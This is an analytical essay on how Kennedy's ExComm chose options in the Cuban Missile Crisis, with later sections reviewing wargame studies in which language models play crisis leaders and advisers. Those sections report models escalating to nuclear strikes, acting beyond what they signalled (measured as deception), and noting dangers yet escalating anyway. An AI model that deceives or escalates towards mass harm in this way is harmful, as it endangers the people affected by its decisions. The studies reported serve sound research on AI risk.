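The sociologist David Gibson studied the conversations on the tapes, looking at who spoke next, who interrupted, and which remarks anyone took up. His book *Talk at the Brink* (2012) grew out of this work. In *Avoiding catastrophe* (Gibson, 2011), he asked how the group chose one option when all of them looked bad. He argued that the advisers mainly told each other stories about the future, in which the Americans acted, the Soviets answered, and the Americans had to respond.

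Gibson thinks Kennedy could choose the blockade only because the group stopped discussing the danger that might follow it. While the navy stopped ships, Soviet crews in Cuba would finish their work on the missiles. If Khrushchev then refused to withdraw them, the Americans would have to attack missiles that were ready to fire. On 16 October McNamara had insisted that any strike come before the missiles were ready.

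Gibson lists five ways the group failed to discuss the danger fully. Speakers didn't mention it where it was relevant (omission), began to mention it and stopped themselves (self-censorship), or described it too vaguely for anyone to tell how bad it was (ambiguation). Sometimes a speaker did mention it and nobody responded (uptake failure), or somebody cut the story off before it reached the attack (narrative interdiction). All of this could happen without a plot, and without anyone noticing.

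Gibson's account is more disturbing than Anderson's, in which a group learns what it cares about from objections. If Gibson is right, whether an objection has any effect also depends on accidents of conversation, and a group can settle on an option because its members have stopped discussing the option's worst consequence.

The danger did come up outside the recordings. On 19 October Taylor told the group that choosing the blockade meant giving up the strike, because the missiles would soon be operational, and on the 20th Kennedy said there might be fifty operational missiles by mid-December. The group therefore knew of the danger, though "suppressed" could still mean that nobody thought through its consequences. The defence officials who decided on the 19th that a strike could come later do not seem to have answered Taylor.

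The other difficulty is that Gibson's method requires tapes, and Kennedy recorded none of the discussions on 17 October, on the night of the 18th, on the afternoon of the 19th or on the 20th. The group made many of its choices in those meetings. By the 20th the group also had an ordinary reason to worry less about delay. CIA officers reported that sixteen missiles were already operational, so an immediate strike would have carried much of the same risk as a later one.

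In a later chapter, *Turn-Taking and Geopolitics in the Making of Decisions*, Gibson (2012) connected his findings to the "garbage can" model of organisations. In this model, problems, solutions and people move in and out of meetings somewhat independently, and a solution may become attached to a problem partly because both are present at the same time. Gibson accepts that the ExComm had a clear goal, to remove the missiles. But its members made up the options as they talked, and these were only loosely connected to the goal. The blockade, for example, stopped ships but left the missiles where they were.

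Gibson also doubts that caution explains why Kennedy let a Soviet tanker through. He thinks Kennedy could not decide whether to stop it, but also could not keep putting off the decision. This seems plausible, because a planner can postpone a choice about an air strike until the next day, but a moving tanker will eventually reach Cuba unless someone decides to stop it.

According to Gibson, the advisers worked on 27 October to exclude President Kennedy from deciding how to answer Khrushchev's two offers. The tape partly supports this, including Robert Kennedy's joke about drafting the letter without his brother there to pick at it. But that evening the president excluded several of the same advisers from a more important decision, to give a secret assurance about the Jupiters.

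### One aim and its price

Alexander George wrote about the crisis without these tapes, in George, Hall and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1971). He examined how a government can use threats and limited pressure to make an opponent undo something, instead of destroying it by force. George called the air strike a "quick, decisive" military strategy. The blockade was an attempt at coercive diplomacy because it relied on Khrushchev to remove the missiles.

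George held that Kennedy set one limited objective and "consistently followed" it. Kennedy wanted the missiles removed, "no more and no less". He did not try to use the occasion to overthrow Castro, because the harm and risks would have been too great. In this account, Kennedy changed options because he found a less dangerous way to pursue the same aim. The blockade let him start a confrontation without immediately using force, and he could adjust it from day to day.

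George and colleagues identify a "critical gap" in the first week's deliberations, because nobody had worked out how stopping ships would remove the missiles already in Cuba. The accounts available to George also hardly mentioned whether Soviet leaders could retreat once they had committed themselves. He thought Kennedy's opinion of Khrushchev had decided the matter. According to Robert Kennedy, the president believed from the start that Khrushchev was a rational man who would change his position if he had enough time and saw American determination. The president was also ready to give Khrushchev something real in return.

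The tapes support George on the last point. Kennedy talked on 18 October of offering the Jupiters, before he had chosen the blockade and nine days before Khrushchev publicly asked for them. The tapes fit less well with George's claim that Kennedy, as chairman, hid his own leanings to avoid influencing his advisers. On 16 October Kennedy told them within about an hour that they were "certainly" going to strike the missiles.

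The phrase "no more and no less" is also too simple, because Kennedy added the Soviet bombers to his demands on 22 October and suggested reviving the covert campaign against Castro on the 26th.

*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) uses the positions of key ExComm members to test whether leaders choose differently when the other side can retaliate with nuclear weapons. It finds that this ability to retaliate was a crucial predictor of their choices. The finding closely fits McNamara, who on 18 October would consider a full invasion only if Cuba had no working nuclear weapons. But it fits the Joint Chiefs badly. On the morning of 28 October, LeMay still wanted to attack the next day, although Wheeler's staff believed that all the medium-range missile sites were operational.

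George also admitted that historians could not know how far Kennedy would have gone to remove the missiles. Khrushchev gave way before Kennedy had to choose between an air strike and leaving the missiles in Cuba, so the limits of his determination "were not in fact fully tested". Some of the lessons officials drew lacked this caution. In the opening chapter of his collection, Nathan writes that they took the crisis as proof that civilians could use measured amounts of force, and quotes McNamara as saying afterwards: "There is no such thing as strategy, only crisis management."

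### Whose aims counted

George wrote as if the United States were a single decision-maker and Kennedy's calculations were the government's. Graham Allison criticized this approach, and his *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) explained the blockade in three ways. He developed these explanations in *Essence of Decision* (1971) and revised them with Philip Zelikow in 1999, when they had the tapes.

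The rational actor model treats the government as one person with goals, who compares the consequences of each option and picks the best. On this model, the government chose the blockade because it showed resolve, left the next move to Khrushchev and might not lead to war. Allison thought the model was weak because a clever analyst can find goals that make almost any action look rational.

In the organisational model, a government is a collection of large bodies with their own routines and plans, and leaders can choose only from what those bodies are ready to do. Kennedy wanted a small, clean air strike, but the air force had a large one. The navy already had ships in the area and plans for a blockade. The model explains the growth of the air strike better than any account of Kennedy's aims does. It also explains how an option could bring an unwanted aim with it, since the services had designed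 their invasion plans to overthrow Castro. But it does not explain the navy's attitude to the blockade. On 20 October Admiral George Anderson, who had to plan it, protested that it was too late to be useful, even though it was what his service was best prepared to carry out.

Allison's third model, governmental politics, treats a decision as the result of bargaining between officials with different jobs, interests and influence. He gave great weight to what he called a "triple alliance" of McNamara, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen, who came to support a blockade on 17 October. The president trusted them more than he trusted most supporters of the air strike, who included McCone and Acheson. If this is right, the government's aim could change because different people had won the argument, even if nobody had changed his mind.

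A man's job was a poor guide to his opinion, though. McNamara and the Joint Chiefs all worked at the Pentagon but disagreed all week. Bundy held the same job throughout, but he wanted a narrow strike on 16 October, opposed any action on the 18th and supported an air strike again on the 19th.

In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) complained that scholars had seldom examined the internal logic of the three models, despite the enormous influence of Allison's book. They concluded that all three needed substantial reformulation. One problem with applying the models to this crisis is that an analyst can switch between them whenever the evidence becomes awkward, explaining the small strike's failure by air force routine and the blockade's success by Kennedy's friendships. The models are still useful for finding causes that someone who looked only at Kennedy would miss.

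### A group that argued well?

The psychologist Irving Janis was more interested in whether the group had argued properly than in why it chose the blockade. He called it groupthink when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop testing their assumptions. His main example from Kennedy's government was the Bay of Pigs, and he used the ExComm as an example of much the same people doing better. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that his advisers would speak freely. They consulted outsiders, split into smaller groups, and criticized each other's plans.

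In *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Qureshi (2026) disagrees with Janis on two grounds. She argues that false premises guided the ExComm throughout, above all the belief that Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba as part of a plan against West Berlin. She also says that the White House punished dissent by smearing Stevenson as an appeaser for wanting a peaceful settlement.

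Historians still disagree about whether Khrushchev's motive was Berlin. Morgan regards the theory as almost abandoned, but Allison and Zelikow defended it in the 1999 edition of their book. Whether or not it is right, the advisers tested their plans much harder than they tested their explanation of Khrushchev's motives. If they were wrong about Berlin, group pressure was not necessarily the cause, because Ball suspected a bargain over Berlin on the first evening, before there was any consensus to conform to.

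Qureshi describes Stevenson as favouring a solution short of a blockade, but the minutes of 20 October record him supporting the blockade and wanting to offer concessions with it. The "Munich" story appeared in December, so it could not have silenced anyone in October. Kennedy's private opinion of Stevenson also seems to have been better than the story suggests. In a memoir that Cohn quotes, two of Kennedy's aides recalled that after the meeting of the 20th Kennedy defended Stevenson to his brother, saying that nobody else had had the guts to make the argument. If so, Kennedy valued the dissent in private but later helped the press to ridicule it, which would have made any adviser who found out more careful about dissenting again.

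The peaceful outcome can lead people to overrate the ExComm's discussions, since even a group that argues well may need luck. According to Morgan, recent histories tend to treat the crisis as "a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe" and no longer as an American victory. The ExComm did not know that there were nuclear weapons in Cuba for use against an invasion, and following Janis's rules for good discussion could not have revealed them.

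### A decision before the debate had ended

Janis and Anderson both assumed that the meetings mattered to the decision, but Cohn doubted it. She argued that Kennedy had settled on a blockade by 18 October, while the ExComm went on debating until the afternoon of the 20th, and that the group's real job was to produce agreement on his choice.

Part of Cohn's evidence predates the crisis. On 1 October, after an intelligence briefing that raised the possibility of offensive missiles in Cuba, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs had Admiral Dennison alerted to prepare for a blockade. Two days later Dennison's command issued a blockade order, and the Atlantic Fleet began to rearrange its ships under cover of a planned amphibious exercise, aiming to finish by 20 October. Cohn suggests that Kennedy may therefore have been inclined towards a blockade before the ExComm met.

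These preparations made a blockade feasible, but they are weak evidence of what Kennedy wanted. Until then planners had considered a blockade only alongside an air strike or an invasion. On 15 October McNamara told the Chiefs that the president wanted no military action for three months. Cohn also points out that Kennedy was already thinking about details of a blockade at the first meeting, such as whether submarines could get past it. But Kennedy was talking about a blockade that would follow bombing, and he ended the meeting by saying that they would bomb.

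Cohn's evidence from 18 October on is much better. Sorensen wrote that the president had moved to the blockade camp by that Thursday. Kenneth O'Donnell, another aide, recalled asking Kennedy the next day what he would do without a consensus. "I'll make my own decision anyway," Kennedy said. He told his brother and Sorensen to pull the group together. Sorensen then complained to the others that they were not serving the president well and left to draft a speech announcing a blockade. Cohn dates Kennedy's instruction to the 18th in some passages and to the 19th in another, but the 19th is almost certainly right because he gave it after meeting the Joint Chiefs.

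The end of that week also looks more like persuasion than deliberation. On the morning of 21 October, each adviser brought a written recommendation, as Robert Kennedy had asked, but the president declined to collect them. At 10:00, according to Cohn, he gave Rusk and McNamara final approval for the blockade. At 11:30 he heard the air force's case for a strike, which he had supposedly been waiting for. The next day he asked the ExComm to treat the blockade as a consensus that everyone had helped reach, and to "sing one song" in public.

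Thursday's events weaken Cohn's argument. On that day's tape, Kennedy is still planning a Saturday air strike, and three advisers come out for a blockade only after he has left the room. When he said that night that opinion had switched, he seems to have been describing his advisers' views as well as his own. Cohn's main witnesses also worked for Kennedy and wrote after his death, when they had good reason to make him look decisive. Even O'Donnell says Kennedy made up his mind by Friday morning, and by then he had heard two days of argument.

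### Testing the explanations

A fair test has to distinguish a change of aim from a new understanding of the consequences. One way is to ask whether somebody began to rank two outcomes differently without having learned anything new about how to reach them or what would follow. If Ball decides that he would rather lose the Jupiter missiles than invade Cuba after hearing what an invasion would involve, he has learned about the consequences, so this test would not count it as a change of aim. Without a rule like this, the claim that a leader's aim stayed constant can't be refuted, since one can always say that he had secretly been willing to accept whatever he ended up accepting.

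| Date | Statement or act | Explanation it supports | Explanation it troubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October, midday | Kennedy says they will certainly strike the missiles | Constant aim | Kennedy led the group to a blockade |
| 16 October, evening | McNamara proposes a blockade that leaves the missiles in Cuba | Changing aims | Constant aim |
| 18 October | Kennedy suggests offering the Jupiters | Constant aim | Changing aims |
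| 19 October | Kennedy tells his brother and Sorensen to pull the group together | Kennedy led | The group's debate decided the matter |
| 20 to 22 October | Kennedy says he can live with the bombers, then demands their removal | Changing aims | Constant aim |
| 27 October, afternoon | Ball and McCone accept a trade after McNamara describes the likely war | Constant aim, new price | Kennedy led |
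| 27 October, evening | Kennedy lets his advisers persuade him to answer the private letter | The group's debate mattered | Kennedy led |

The idea that aims changed is most convincing for the first few days and for the advisers as a group. On 16 October they did not even agree that the missiles had to go, as McNamara's package shows. On the 20th Rusk was still proposing a freeze, which Kennedy turned into a demand for removal the next day. The bombers are an even clearer case. Kennedy said on the 20th that he could live with them, but by the 22nd his demand included them, though nobody had learned anything new about them in between. He kept the quarantine in force until Khrushchev met this wider demand, which counts against reading it as a bargaining position to be given away later.

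For more than a week before he approved the secret assurance, Kennedy had been willing in principle to give up the Jupiter missiles, so a change of aim does not explain his decision to do so. He did not know whether Khrushchev would insist on their removal, or whether the allies would have to find out.

A constant aim explains most here if it is applied to Kennedy from about 18 October. From then on he wanted the missiles out without a nuclear war, and he changed his mind mainly about which methods could achieve that. On 26 October he concluded that the blockade could not do it alone. On the 27th he argued that refusing a trade would hurt the alliance more than accepting one. Both were judgements about consequences. But describing the process as learning the consequences of each option makes it sound more orderly than it was. If Gibson is right, Kennedy chose the blockade while he and his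 advisers were ignoring some of its drawbacks.

Cohn's explanation, that Kennedy used his advisers only to approve his own decisions, is strongest for 19 to 22 October and for the private meeting on the evening of the 27th. It fails on the 16th, when Kennedy was leading the group towards bombing. It also does not fit the reply to Khrushchev, because Kennedy let the letter go out even though he was sure that Thompson was wrong about what Khrushchev would accept.

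Bundy is a useful check on these explanations because he seems to have changed his mind so often. On 18 October he doubted that the United States could keep its base in Turkey, and on the 27th he argued all day against trading the missiles there. He was probably defending the allies' confidence all along, despite what looks like a new aim. He supported the secret assurance as soon as Rusk suggested it, probably because the allies would not be told.

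## Experiments with language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't rerun October 1962 to find out whether Ball's objection to a surprise attack or Rusk's idea of a private assurance changed the outcome, but they can run a simulated crisis many times. Since 2023 several groups have run such simulations with language models, AI systems trained on text that answer and act through text. The models have played leaders, advisers and enemies, and in one experiment they played out the thirteen days themselves.

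### Restaging the thirteen days

*From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designs social-science experiments. A language model called the Screenwriter turns a user's request into a script, which includes a storyline, factors to vary and outcomes to record. Other models, called the Directors, criticise the drafts and choose one. The system then creates actors, who play out the script one day at a time. For the missile crisis, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the Screenwriter and GPT-5 mini for the Directors, and began with the request "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis."

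The script had only two actors, the United States and the Soviet Union, so it included no ExComm and no debate between Kennedy and his advisers. Over the thirteen simulated days, the estimated chance of peace mostly rose. The chance of war rose briefly on October 19 and again on October 23 and 24, when the script introduced new events. The run ended in "peaceful resolution, but tense relations".

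The researchers measured how closely the actors had followed history by comparing their decisions with ten dated actions, from the creation of the ExComm to the secret deal. Sentence-BERT, a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, gave a score of 53.5, and GPT-5 mini gave 72.5. The researchers then reran the crisis with a Kennedy who always took a hard line. Small-scale fighting broke out on the 23rd and 24th, and the run ended in a limited conflict. The scores fell to 50.9 and 66.3.

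Those drops are small, given that the superpowers settled peacefully in one run and fought in the other. Sentence-BERT rated the second run less than three points further from history. A score that changes so little when war breaks out can't be used to tell whether a model chose the blockade or the trade. The list of historical actions also wrongly has the Soviet ships turning back at the quarantine line. They turned long before they reached it, so an actor that got this right could have lost points for it.

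The method is a bigger problem than the scores. A Director checks the actors against the storyline as they play, and if they stray, the system introduces a "Correction Event" to bring them back. This suits a faithful re-enactment, but it means that the system was steering the actors. When Guo and colleagues removed the Directors' oversight, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 72.5 to 51.4. When they gave the actors only simple identity labels, it fell to 42.1.

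The models' training text also includes a great deal about the Cuban Missile Crisis. A model that orders a blockade on 20 October may be repeating what it has read, whereas Kennedy's advisers needed four days of argument to reach that choice and did not know how the crisis would end. To test whether a model could arrive at a blockade on its own, researchers would need a crisis it could not recognise. The hardline run departs from the historical record, but the researchers had fixed Kennedy's attitude in advance, so it mainly shows that a model will follow instructions to be tough.

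### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) invented two nuclear powers to avoid a known ending, though he took a good deal from the Cold War. One has a young, Harvard-educated president who has suffered early setbacks abroad, and the other has an unpredictable party leader of humble origins. Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google), all since replaced by newer models, played these leaders. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

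On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do, which Payne calls the signal, and chose what it would actually do, which he calls the action. The two could differ, and both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a number, hidden from the models, that marked how far it escalated. At the nuclear levels, a random accident sometimes pushed an action higher than the model had chosen, and only the side that had the accident was told about it.

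Separating signals from actions let Payne measure deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. In the middle of the scale, where the nuclear options begin, its actions went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals about three-quarters of the time, and when they differed, it more often did less than it had signalled. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

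On 27 October 1962 Kennedy conceded more in private than he admitted in public. The models in Payne's simulation could not have done the same, because they had no private channel to each other.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight with a deadline. The furthest it typically went without a deadline was to move battlefield nuclear weapons forward, but with one it typically went beyond threatening the enemy's cities. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude won less often with a deadline, winning all six of its open-ended games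 against the other models but only two of six with a deadline.

Payne (2026) remarks in *Shall we play a game?* that models are starting to support human strategists' decisions, though nobody is handing ChatGPT the nuclear codes. On 20 and 28 October, Kennedy's generals spoke of a last chance to attack. An AI adviser that reacted to deadlines as GPT-5.2 did might have strengthened their case both times.

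The evidence on deadlines is weaker than the win rates suggest, though. Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, so GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to more frightening scenarios as well as to the deadlines. In one briefing, the player read that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another that all options must be considered when the alternative was the destruction of the nation. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the two effects, and a dozen games is a small sample.

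Players used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2's choice to the top level. Using a nuclear weapon rarely made the opponent back down. Payne puts the share at 18 per cent in one place and at 4 of 28 cases in another.

### Why no model conceded

Eight of the thirty options were concessions, and the smallest were only symbolic gestures of restraint. No model picked any of the eight in about 650 choices. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

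The real crisis ended because both sides made concessions. If language models can't concede, they would have been useless or even harmful on the last weekend of the crisis.

But the rules of the game explain much of this. On each turn, the side that had escalated further took territory from the other, roughly in proportion to the gap between their actions, and a player that got far enough ahead won outright. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory and got nothing in return. None of the thirty options was an exchange like Kennedy's private offer to remove the Jupiters if Khrushchev first removed his own missiles. A player could announce a conditional offer, but both sides moved at once, so neither could wait for the other to withdraw first. If both had chosen the same withdrawal on the same turn, neither would have lost territory, but each would have done better by staying put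 while the other withdrew.

The briefings also gave the models reasons not to back down. In one scenario, allied governments had said that backing down would make them reconsider their commitments. Bundy gave Kennedy a similar warning on 27 October, and Kennedy questioned it. The models could have questioned their briefings too, and occasionally one did. In a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy strike, Claude noted significant gaps in its intelligence and began by returning its forces to their starting positions.

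The rules don't fully explain why the models never tried a small concession. The models were sometimes willing to return to the starting positions, and a symbolic gesture would have given up barely more territory. GPT-5.2 wrote repeatedly in the open-ended games that it wanted to keep nuclear risks down, so one might expect it to try a small concession at least once to see how the opponent responded. Payne's worry about training may therefore have some merit, but his game could not have shown whether a model would propose the Jupiter trade.

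### Simulated advisers

The simulated leaders in Payne's experiment had no advisers. In 1962, plans often changed because one adviser objected to another's, so it matters whether models can change each other's plans by objecting.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model run eight countries for 14 simulated days while another worked out the consequences. They tried five models and scored how far the countries escalated. According to Payne, several of the models tended to escalate. Each country was a single player, so the study did not test disagreement within a cabinet.

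*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts with language models in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the humans on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive a simulated team was, and how many actions it took, depended on whether the model wrote out a discussion among the team's members or stated the team's decisions directly. The written discussions lacked real interaction between the players, and the simulations did not reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

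If the members of a simulated council mostly talk past each other, Ball's objection would persuade nobody. Today's models may well simulate debate better than those of early 2024. But a discussion written entirely by one model still differs from the ExComm, where Thompson knew things about Khrushchev that the others did not.

In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a crisis game with two councils, one human and one AI. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the game, in which Chinese forces surrounded an American destroyer that had broken down near Taiwan. On the human council, nine people, several of them former officials, played the deputy heads of government departments and other senior figures. OpenAI's GPT-4 played all nine roles on the AI council. Institute staff played China and responded to each council separately over three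 turns.

The human council threatened force and sent warships to escort merchant shipping, while GPT-4 recommended diplomacy and defensive measures. China backed down against the humans but invaded two small Taiwanese islands in the game against GPT-4. This result seems to support LeMay's preference for force, but each council played only one game. The people playing China were Americans, and they heard some of the human council's discussions.

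GPT-4's ideas were more useful than its overall strategy. It proposed plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, and a campaign to answer Chinese propaganda, none of which the human council had considered. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas and often adopted them. But GPT-4 left several of the organisers' questions unanswered, and the staff did not ask again, to keep the game realistic.

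In April 2025, the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with the intelligence agencies, teamed people with language models in a simulated crisis. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, report that six players worked on a response to a crisis between fictional countries, each with an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. The players chose their assistants from six characters, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Strategist, and used them to look up facts, compare courses of action and draft recommendations.

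Three-quarters of the players who answered the survey said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Evidently not all six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. No group played without assistants for comparison, and the new suggestions were not necessarily good. Letting players pick their assistant's character is also risky, because someone who already wants to bomb can choose the Aggressor and get a detailed list of ways to do it.

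### Models that held back

Payne's models escalated readily, but other models, including GPT-4 in the Taiwan game, have been cautious. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe 2026) describes a game that the George Mason institute ran in November 2025, in which "ChatGPT 4.0" played Russia against fifteen military representatives of NATO countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters. The instructions required the model to weigh Russia's priorities and subtract a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

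The model put steady pressure on NATO without starting a war. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coast guard ships, banned some oil exports and released staged film of the boarding. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons. Experts on Russia thought this too rational for the Kremlin, and Wolfe believes the game's penalty for escalation was partly responsible. Payne's game rewarded escalation, and in both games the models' behaviour fitted the incentives. The games used different models, so the comparison proves little about either, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model's behaviour in a single game shows a fixed tendency.

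The simulated Russia also never tried a direct message between heads of state, although private letters and a private meeting did much to resolve the crisis in 1962. The suggestions in its instructions had not included such a message.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison and also found less aggression. It gave six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and a newer version of Claude than the one Payne tested, the same briefings and choices as groups of students. The four simulations were about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability, cooperation and reducing risk.

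Both the models and the students took more severe actions in the second round. The increase was sharper for Claude and Gemini than for the students, while GPT-5.2 changed comparatively little. The models also matched the students less often in the second round, choosing the same action 16 to 33 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25 to 54 per cent in the first.

Solopova and colleagues conclude that models and people diverge as a crisis develops. They may be right, but their figures exaggerate the divergence. The wildfire simulation, which produced the closest agreement, had only one round, so it raised the agreement scores for the first round but not the second. A model that disagreed with the students was also not necessarily wrong, because the students are not a standard of good judgement.

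Researchers have also begun to test models on problems where concessions are normal. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation, and arms control depends on each side giving something up in return for something else.

### Revising options and revising aims

These experiments record what the models did far more carefully than what they wanted.

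| Study | What the models could do | What it recorded about aims |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Act freely, with corrections back to the storyline | No changes reported, though the actors could adjust their goals |
| Payne | Choose one of 30 actions | Whatever the models mentioned in their reasoning |
| Jaffer and Jones | Recommend anything, and choose from a list | Rankings of seven goals, many of them missing |
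| Brennan and colleagues | Advise human players | No changes reported |
| Wolfe | Propose any set of Russian actions | Priorities that the designers had set |
| Solopova and colleagues | Choose from three to six actions in each category | The kinds of argument the models gave |

Models can change their options. Late in one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 went from a conventional attack to a campaign of nuclear strikes in a single turn. It is less clear that models change options for good reasons. Payne's models sometimes pointed out a danger and carried on anyway. Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened the enemy's cities in the same turn. Gemini raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be cover for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat. In the ExComm, someone other than the person proposing the plan often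 saw the danger and could raise it again.

There is much less evidence on aims. A deadline changes the consequences of waiting, because there is no later turn in which to recover, so a player with the same aims could wait in a game without a deadline and attack in a game with one. GPT-5.2 may therefore not have changed its aim from avoiding nuclear war to avoiding defeat, although its behaviour under a deadline looks like such a change.

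Only the Taiwan game asked players directly to rank their goals as the crisis went on. The human council at first ranked the safety of American servicemen high, but moved it down sharply once the destroyer was working again and gave more weight to keeping the strait open and resolving the crisis peacefully. Jaffer and Jones report that GPT-4 ranked the servicemen's safety first throughout, and they doubt whether a model could advise leaders whose priorities were shifting.

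That doubt rests on little evidence. GPT-4 ranked the goals of only four of its nine deputies on the first turn and of none on the second. On the third turn, the staff forgot to ask for individual rankings and requested only a group recommendation. The humans' change is also less impressive than it sounds, because they had stopped worrying about a ship that was no longer in danger.

Both councils also had to rank the same seven goals and could not add others. A questionnaire written on the morning of 16 October 1962 would probably have listed removing the missiles, protecting Berlin and avoiding war, but probably would not have covered Americans' reluctance to carry out a Pearl Harbor of their own, which by the 20th was one of the main arguments against the air strike.

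## What an AI planner would have needed to take part

In his master's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, US Army major Berkoff (1997) imagined a machine adviser to Kennedy that could search, simulate and learn, and asked what it would have changed in October 1962. No such system existed when he wrote the thesis.

Berkoff listed ways leaders decide badly. They judge an opponent by stereotype, trust whatever they remember most easily, fit new facts to old beliefs, and act hastily under stress. He then described how the machine would have corrected these errors in three of Kennedy's decisions.

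Berkoff's best idea was to treat "the missiles must go" as a decision Kennedy could have made differently. The machine would have shown Kennedy how the demand looked from Moscow and suggested ways to let Khrushchev retreat early. Berkoff was less clear about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. He thought the machine might have found a settlement that left them there, but also that it would have recommended removing them sooner.

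The weakness of the thesis is that Berkoff gave his machine whatever abilities it needed. He wrote that in every task of decision-making it "exceeds human capabilities and expectations", so the experiment could hardly fail. He has it give Kennedy a sound profile of Khrushchev, for example, though American intelligence officers who had studied Khrushchev for years still doubted in September that he would risk sending missiles. He also has it predict what Kennedy's advisers would recommend, but a profile of Robert Kennedy from 16 October, when he was wondering about a pretext for war, would have been out of date by the 18th.

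The records of the thirteen days allow a harder test, because they describe moments when a planner without a particular ability would have given bad advice.

| What the planner would have to do | Episode that shows why |
|---|---|
| Treat a stated aim as provisional | 20 to 22 October: Kennedy says he can live with the Soviet bombers, then demands their removal |
| Propose options nobody requested | 16 October: McNamara suggests a blockade while the others are comparing air strikes |
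| Trace consequences past the first move | 16 October: Robert Kennedy asks what would stop the Soviets from rebuilding the sites |
| Object, and say which aim the objection protects | 18 October: Ball and McNamara oppose a surprise strike for different reasons |
| Keep plans ready without pushing for their use | 27 October: Kennedy declines to order the retaliation planned four days earlier |
| Tell public aims from private ones | 20 October: the advisers leave Castro's overthrow out of the speech but do not give it up |
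| Know who can change an aim | 21 October: Rusk asks for a freeze, and Kennedy decides to demand removal |
| Work with secrets that only part of the group shares | 27 October: Kennedy and eight advisers know about the assurance on the Jupiters |

### One decision in numbers

Suppose a planner scores four options from 0 to 10 on each of four aims. For each option, it multiplies each score by the weight the leader gives that aim, then adds the results. The numbers below are invented. The trade option is a public trade like the one Khrushchev proposed on 27 October.

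| | Remove the missiles | Avoid general war | Keep warnings credible | Hold the alliance together | Total, 16 October | Total, 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on 16 October | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% | – | – |
| Weight on 27 October | 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% | – | – |
| Limited strike | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| General strike | 8 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Blockade | 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
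| Public trade | 8 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

The limited strike ranks first with the weights of 16 October but third with those of 27 October, when the trade ranks first by a wide margin. A planner that had fixed its weights on the first morning would still have recommended an air strike eleven days later.

The ranking can also change while the weights stay the same. By 27 October the Americans had learned that a limited strike would miss some missiles and would probably lead to an invasion. Suppose its score for removing the missiles drops from 7 to 5 and its score for avoiding war from 4 to 1, and the general strike loses a point for the missiles it would miss. The trade then leads even with the weights of 16 October, at 5.9, and the limited strike comes last at 5.0.

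Kennedy's view of the consequences probably changed more than his aims did. The planner could not tell which had changed just from hearing that he now preferred a trade, so it would have to ask. If new photographs made the small strike look promising again, for example, a leader who had only learned about consequences would go back to bombing, but not one who had changed how he weighed his aims.

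A new option can also change the ranking. Rusk's private assurance kept the trade secret from the allies and the public. If that secrecy raises the trade's credibility score from 2 to 6 and its alliance score from 3 to 7, the trade scores 7.5 with the 16 October weights, higher than any other option.

Taking such totals literally would be a mistake. If the planner moves five percentage points from credibility to avoiding war in the 16 October weights, the public trade already beats the limited strike, by 6.25 to 6.2. No president could state his weights that precisely. The blockade also never comes first, although Kennedy chose it, because the table scores every option as if it were the last move. Much of the blockade's appeal was that a strike or a trade could still follow it.

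### An assistant that does not know the goal

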